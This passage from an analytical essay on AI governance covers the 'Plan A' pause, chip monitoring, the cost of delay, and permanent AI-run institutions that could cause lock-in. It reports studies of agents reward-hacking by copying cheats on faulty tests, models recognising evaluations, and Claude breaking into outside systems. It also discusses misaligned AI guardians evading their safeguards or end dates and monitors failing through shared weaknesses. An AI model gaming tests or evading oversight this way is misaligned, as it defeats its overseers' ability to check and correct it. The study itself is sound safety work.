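In another respect, the model is too pessimistic about Plan A. Gan assumes the cheating country can use its whole research programme, which grows with its computing power. If Plan A's audits worked, the country would have only its hidden chips, and new chips would go to monitored data centres. The clock would then mainly measure the danger that a country openly seized its own data centres or tricked the inspectors inside them. The clock would stop altogether if the pause also froze the supply of chips, which favours the compromise.

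The dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. Some results depend on these choices in unexpected ways. The example gives a race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the 80 per cent risk that Gan's own simulation produces, the leader would rather stay paused than restart a race, so it can't credibly threaten to respond. Safety research makes that threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Even with these changes, Gan finds that an agreement needs cheaper or better monitoring each year just to remain as secure as it was.

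### Whether chip controls create a surveillance state

Many critics called Plan A a blueprint for a surveillance state. Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan's rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He thinks this would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America, with little effect on anyone else.

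Home computers and phones would be exempt at first, because training one leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's home computers and phones, linked together. If production were on course to double, governments might have to cap and tax it, or require designs that can't train AI. Such designs are hard to specify, because AI and computer graphics use much of the same arithmetic. A law that prevents people from running certain programs on their own computers would also be more intrusive than a tax.

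Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom. The team hopes to make up for it by requiring companies to publish their methods, which would let about ten companies in three to six countries stay close to the leader. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and drop the requirement to publish.

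The comparison with medicines works well for factories but less well for the use of AI. The critic of the deal's missing rules points out that if most work and politics come to depend on AI, whoever can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything. Plan A promises that some services will keep no record of customers' requests. But the critic says that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would carry the full guarantee. A partial guarantee would cover 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have none. The agreement has no penalty for a government that breaks the promise, and people could no longer avoid surveillance by running a new open-weight model on their own machines.

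The team replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, or even without the ban on open-weight models. It also argued that surveillance would be worse if AI development continued unchecked, because fewer companies and countries would control the best models. Alexander adds that monitoring already exists. OpenAI staff debated whether to alert the police about a user's violent messages months before that user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026.

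Séb Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, objects that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have. He also complains that Plan A's verification system would detect countries that broke the deal but not governments that abused it. The AI Futures Project quotes this complaint in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and answers that the American government can already look inside data centres and take control of companies, while Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government sees.

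That answer is convincing for training, where publication exposes officials as well as companies. It doesn't cover customers' conversations, which nobody wants to publish. Existing legal powers also usually require officials to ask a company for records, and equipment already installed in every data centre would make it easier to skip that step. The critics are therefore wrong about registering chips but have a strong case against monitoring use. A better version of the plan would limit monitoring to training and put the privacy guarantees into the treaty.

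Mowshowitz notices that people who consider any control on chips tyrannical mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming. He agrees with Vitalik Buterin that the real disagreement is about whether it is. The controls are not justified if AI will remain an ordinary technology, but if it won't, the critics need some other way to prevent a company or government from using it to take power.

### The price of waiting

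If superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters, each year of delay means that people die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers this loss from the point of view of people alive now. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Even a 97 per cent chance of immediate extinction would then leave people with slightly more expected years of life than they have today.

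Waiting could improve these odds, so people should not necessarily accept them. Bostrom adds safety progress, a preference for earlier benefits and the declining value of extra years to his models. In these models, the best course under many assumptions is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Plan A follows a similar sequence, but its pause is longer and it also slows progress towards AGI.

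About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would save nearly all of those people, a year's delay is worth it to people now alive only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent with a one-year mutual pause, 7 per cent with two years, 2.3 per cent with three and 1.5 per cent with four. On these figures, the first three years would easily be worth it, but the fourth, which removes 0.8 points, barely would.

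Those figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If the other country continues with weaker safety research, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 per cent instead of 7. A badly designed pause could have all the drawbacks of waiting and add very little safety. If extinction would also prevent the lives of trillions of future people, however, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify decades of delay.

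Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that stopping can prolong a dangerous period. If present technology carries some risk of catastrophe every year, halting progress leaves that risk in place. Suppose the risk is 0.2 per cent a year and later technology would eliminate it. A five-year pause adds about 1 percentage point of risk, a 50-year halt adds nearly 10, and a permanent halt makes catastrophe almost certain. Growth also makes people willing to sacrifice more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer, and survival matters more as their lives improve.

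Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument is powerful against a permanent halt, but it applies less to a short pause before an especially dangerous step. They accept that faster progress can raise the total risk when the danger comes from making an advance rather than from the time spent afterwards. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger equally. A pause stops the danger of training stronger models, while the danger from models already in use continues. In his calibration, a year of safety research cuts the remaining danger by almost two-thirds, which is why the early years of a pause are so valuable. If that research stalled, each further year would add risk without making the next step any safer.

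Alexander applies similar reasoning to risks other than AI. Over five years, he worries much less about nuclear war and engineered pandemics than about AI, but they make up more of the total danger as AI gets safer and the delay gets longer. He thinks the right delay is decades at most, and would be slightly longer than Plan A's if this were the only consideration.

The team doesn't expect its slower path to feel like stagnation. In the scenario, expert-level models make the economy grow so quickly that a yearly payment to every American rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Krier considers such growth implausible, since robots and organisations take time to replace human work. If he is right, people would give up faster progress under Plan A without receiving the enormous payments meant to keep them supporting the agreement, and political support might fade well before 2040.

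## Permanent institutions run by AI systems

Plan A ends with people handing some of their power to AI. It predicts that agreements between governments will fail within decades. An institution run by AI might last much longer, because the AI systems would not age, lose interest or look for ways to cheat. It might also keep a bad rule in force for just as long. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that some values, rules or rulers become very hard to change for a very long time.

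### How much power the AI would have

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might do best to build an AI that holds back the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human intelligence. *Nanny AI* (TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg) describes this AI as mildly superhuman and running a worldwide surveillance network. It would block any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when people prompted it to, and yield control to another AI at a set time.

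The AI Nanny is usually described as temporary, but Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also includes a version that would prevent the Singularity "eternally". The same machine could therefore enforce either a pause or a permanent ban, depending on one instruction.

Plan A gives AI fewer powers. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that in about 2040 people would hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI and keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader would still run their countries from day to day. But if someone staged a coup and tried to launch nuclear weapons, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. *A short summary of AI 2040* says the handover would happen only if people were certain that the AI was fully aligned, meaning it reliably pursued the goals people intended.

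Alexander supports the handover because war, cheating and the collapse of the agreement all result from what people do. Once AI systems prevented these problems, nobody would need to hurry towards superintelligence. He would give the systems until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe.

An AI-enforced constitution would bind governments as well as citizens and have no end date. It might ban certain weapons, guarantee elections or protect one religion.

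| | AI Nanny | Plan A after 2040 | AI-enforced constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls | Worldwide surveillance and the power to block technology | Nuclear weapons and the agreement between countries | Whatever force the rules require |
| People control | Whatever the Nanny permits | Ordinary policy | Whatever the rules leave open |
| End | A set time, set conditions or never | No date | Never, unless the rules provide for one |

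Plan A's line between sovereignty and policy is hard to draw. If two people each claim to have won a presidential election, an AI that controls the missiles and obeys only the lawful president has to decide which of them that is. It would be safer to give the AI only a veto, so that a launch required both a human order and the AI's consent. A misaligned AI could then leave a country undefended but could not start a nuclear war. However, a veto is not enough to enforce the agreement, because enforcement also requires stopping a country that breaks it.

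### Storing the rules

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that institutions run by AI systems could last. It assumes that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

The institution first has to store its rules without error. Computers can do this by keeping extra copies and correcting any that disagree. Suppose one bit in every thousand goes wrong each year in each copy, a far higher error rate than that of real hardware. The institution keeps 17 copies of a terabyte of data, and once a year it resets every bit to the majority value. The chance that even one bit is wrong after a million years is about one in 5,000. Two more copies would keep the data equally safe for about 260 times as long.

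The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. A fire or a meteor could destroy everything in one building, so the copies have to be far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Applying old rules to new questions

Even if a rule is stored perfectly, its meaning can still be unclear in a situation its authors never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors left too little information for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. Their solution is to store whole minds, which could be digital copies of human brains, if those become possible, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

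When a new question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it to judge. The copy would have no later experience that might have changed its values. It would still need to learn the facts, and the way someone presented them could influence its answer. So the institution would start several copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let them compare conclusions.

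Most of the institution's AI systems would have to keep learning to do their jobs, and learning might gradually change their goals. The institution could frequently reset them to an earlier, tested state. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations. These methods would raise serious ethical problems if the systems could suffer.

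Voting among copies of an AI judge would protect against random drift. If each of nine judges had an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about one in 30,000. Voting wouldn't help if they all drifted for the same reason. If there were a 1 per cent chance that one persuasive argument would mislead every copy, the risk would stay at about 1 per cent however many judges there were.

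Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could deal with that problem by avoiding the argument. It could choose an option that was safe, if not ideal, and keep its AI systems away from the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions arose.

### Removing the causes of collapse

Past governments fell for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI.

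| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack or influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | The institution governs the whole world |
| Ageing and death | Stalin's and Mao's successors abandoned many of their policies | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace them |
| New technology that favours other values | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | The institution is too powerful for any newcomer to overtake |
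| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI does the soldiers' work and watches everyone else |
| Natural disaster | Dust from an asteroid impact blocks the sun | AI runs on nuclear power or stored energy |

Caplan regards succession as the weak point of totalitarian regimes, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so an AI's immortality alone would add little stability. It would matter more that a ruler no longer needed human soldiers and officials, who can change sides.

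Natural disasters matter more over such long periods. A common estimate of the risk that one will end human civilisation is one in 10,000 per century. If that stayed constant, civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. The claim that AI-run institutions would be stable therefore depends on AI being much hardier than people, which is plausible because an AI civilisation wouldn't need crops.

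Watching everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year. That much computing power for each of today's 8.3 billion people would cost about six times world output. The price would have to fall more than 600-fold to fit within the $140 a person that Bostrom allowed for the Panopticon. At the historical rates of decline that Finnveden and colleagues cite, that would take 11 to 36 years. They think an institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it kept others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

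### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution run by AI systems could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They are most confident about Earth, because the institution could survive there by letting everything stagnate. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it meets an alien civilisation.

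To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 9.5 million. No record of past performance could establish a risk that low. The argument for permanent AI-run institutions instead lists known causes of collapse and finds an answer to each, so it depends on the list being complete. Finnveden and colleagues call their points about storage and outside threats solid, and those about making AI loyal and keeping it loyal somewhat less certain.

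Their main worry about outside threats is that hackers might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system. GPT-6.2 Astra's capture of AISI's hardest test network strengthens that worry, although a dominant institution would have AI defenders, which the test network lacked.

Making AI loyal may be the hardest step. *Nanny AI* describes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. People who could build a safe Nanny would then have much less need of it.

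Finnveden and colleagues think an AI of roughly human ability would be enough to run a permanent institution, and that its values would only need to be close to the founders'. An AI enforcing a weapons ban could mishandle odd cases as long as it stopped flagrant violations. The AI could also run slowly and be costly to check, because a dominant institution would not let anyone deploy a faster, unsafe competitor.

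That is a good answer for an institution that already dominates the world, but it helps less at the founding, when rivals may still be racing. It helps Goertzel's proposal least, because his Nanny would be more intelligent than the people checking it.

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such an institution is feasible, which does not make it desirable. They list the permanent adoption of bad values among possible existential catastrophes.

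### What an AI guardian could do better than people

AI can read far more than human inspectors can, and with constant attention where they would get bored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 400 working years.

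The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that missed a third of incidents would still have about a 20 per cent chance of finding all four. An earlier AI-run search had left out some relevant records, including those containing one of the four incidents. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where their inspections did not cover undeclared buildings.

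AI could also inspect secret places without revealing what was there, which would reduce the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. An AI inspector could examine a whole military base, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember where the air defences were. If both sides trusted the arrangement, they could monitor each other very thoroughly with little loss of security. Each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI or its computers, and that the AI could send out nothing except its verdict.

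Rival countries could use AI to make promises that would otherwise not be credible, because neither side would have to trust the other's next government to keep them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it.

Such a commitment can be dangerous to carry out. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader sometimes can't credibly threaten to restart the race if its rival cheats. An AI programmed to restart it automatically would make the threat credible. But if the rival cheated anyway, or the AI wrongly detected cheating, the AI would restart the race that both countries wanted to avoid. It would be better to commit the AI to a milder response, such as disabling the rival's chips.

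### Mistakes that nobody could correct

The founders of an institution can be confident and wrong. The American Constitution protected the import of enslaved people until 1808 and forbade any earlier amendment to end that protection. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the protection had been permanent and enforced by an AI, later generations could have recognised the wrong and still had no lawful or practical way to stop it.

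A permanent institution could also prevent people from discovering that it was mistaken. Its methods for avoiding drift include hiding disturbing arguments from its AI systems, and it might have to stop the public from spreading them too. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even an incoherent set of values could remain stable if the institution stopped philosophical progress. The institution might also restrict science to stay stable, since research could lead to better AI than its own. In an emergency, it might then lack knowledge that free researchers would have found.

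The founding of such an institution would attract anyone who wanted lasting power. The United States, China and the European Union produce about 60 per cent of world output but contain only about a quarter of the world's people, so governments with a large majority of economic and military power could agree on rules that most of humanity had no part in writing. A small group of engineers might also train a secret loyalty into the AI, which error correction would then preserve along with everything else.

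If the AI was misaligned from the start, later safeguards would do little, because the AI would be running them. Suppose the founders' tests leave a 10 per cent chance that its goals are seriously wrong. Better storage and more copies wouldn't reduce that chance, and would make any wrong goals last longer. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A.

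But declining to build such an institution might not prevent lock-in. If the chance that some group will create a very stable regime is even 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is about 63 per cent. A group could first secure its rule for a few decades and use that time to extend it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think that some stability may be needed to keep bad values out permanently. Their argument supports a permanent rule against seizing permanent power, but gives much less support to permanent rules about anything else.

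### Whether current AI could be trusted as a guard

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. So nobody today could verify that the condition for Plan A's handover had been met.

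Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the more detailed attempts to show that present models are safe. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But it admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher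 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The review is relevant here because the main reason for reassurance, the models' limited capability, would not apply to an AI guardian. An AI able to defeat every rival could also do great harm, so people would need much stronger evidence about its goals than they have for any present model. The review does not show that Anthropic's models are misaligned, and METR did not test them as inspectors.

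Every proposal for checking AI with AI relies on groups of AI systems, so how they behave in groups also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

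In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four per cent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer running the same model as the agents checked their submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. A model can therefore be good at catching cheats and still cheat on its own tasks, so high scores as a reviewer would not show that an AI inspector would follow its own rules.

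The reviewer's record is also too short to support worldwide monitoring. One miss in 172 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. In the earlier illustration, monitors could miss only one attempt in 80,000 if anyone could build a doomsday weapon. People plotting to build one would also try much harder to hide than Vaid's agents did.

Some results support the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Frequently restarting an AI inspector might therefore remove most of the bad influence of earlier cases.

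Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

These agents were writing programs, not guarding anything, and they cheated on a test that they could not pass honestly. That is very different from helping a government hide a weapon, and the experiments cannot be used to estimate how often AI inspectors would conspire or take bribes. But one bad example that the system appeared to approve changed the behaviour of nearly every agent that saw it, so it is unsafe to assume that many AI inspectors would fail independently.

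### Limits on the guardian

Plan A would have AI models from different companies and countries watch one another. If three models each missed 1 per cent of violations independently, only one violation in a million would escape all three. But if one violation in a thousand exploited a weakness that all three shared, about one in a thousand would escape. Some shared weaknesses are likely, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text.

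Vaid's results suggest that inspectors should reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and that honest inspectors should raise the alarm early. When the record did not label a teammate's cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning, but 82 per cent did so if the system had already accepted the cheat.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would instead divide enforcement between an international body and states. The body could cut off the computing power and models under its control, while states could use shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervene alone. This would make it harder for the international body to become a tyranny, but it would also let any state wreck the agreement, which an AI guardian is supposed to prevent.

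An AI that may only enforce a ban on biological weapons has fewer grounds for interfering than one that must "preserve democracy". But making the institution permanent tends to widen even a narrow mandate, because the AI must prevent anyone from switching it off or building a stronger AI, and so has to monitor computing as well as biology. Goertzel's Nanny would have this wider power explicitly. A mandate can stay narrow only if the institution is not permanent and people can still shut it down.

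Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders approved, such as voting or moral reflection. This would meet much of the objection about mistaken values, but the founders would still have to choose how large a vote to require. A simple majority could remove a vital ban in a moment of anger, while requiring unanimity would let one country block every correction. Under the American Constitution, a state still cannot lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, although the largest state now has more than 60 times the population of the smallest.

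Founders could make it easier to reduce the AI's powers than to increase them. Even then, an AI that controlled the news or counted the votes could influence whether it was amended, so people would need to run elections without its help.

**Expiry.** A fixed end date limits the damage from a mistake and suits a Nanny meant to gain time, but it works poorly against a danger that never goes away. If the institution lapses unless people renew it every 25 years, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of happening, it has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. An easily made weapon would be no less dangerous when the ban on it expired, and more people would probably know how to make it. A ban on such weapons would be safer if it continued by default, with regular votes on whether to end it or change who enforces it.

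A misaligned AI might ignore its end date, just as it might ignore an amendment. A physical limit would be harder to evade. The AI could depend on power stations that people operate, or on chips that wear out in a few years and can be replaced only by human-run factories. Finnveden and colleagues' argument for extreme stability depends on loyal AI systems doing all the essential work. Keeping people in some of those jobs would deliberately restore one of the old causes of collapse. The workers could end the institution by refusing to supply it, and so could anyone able to bribe or threaten enough of them.
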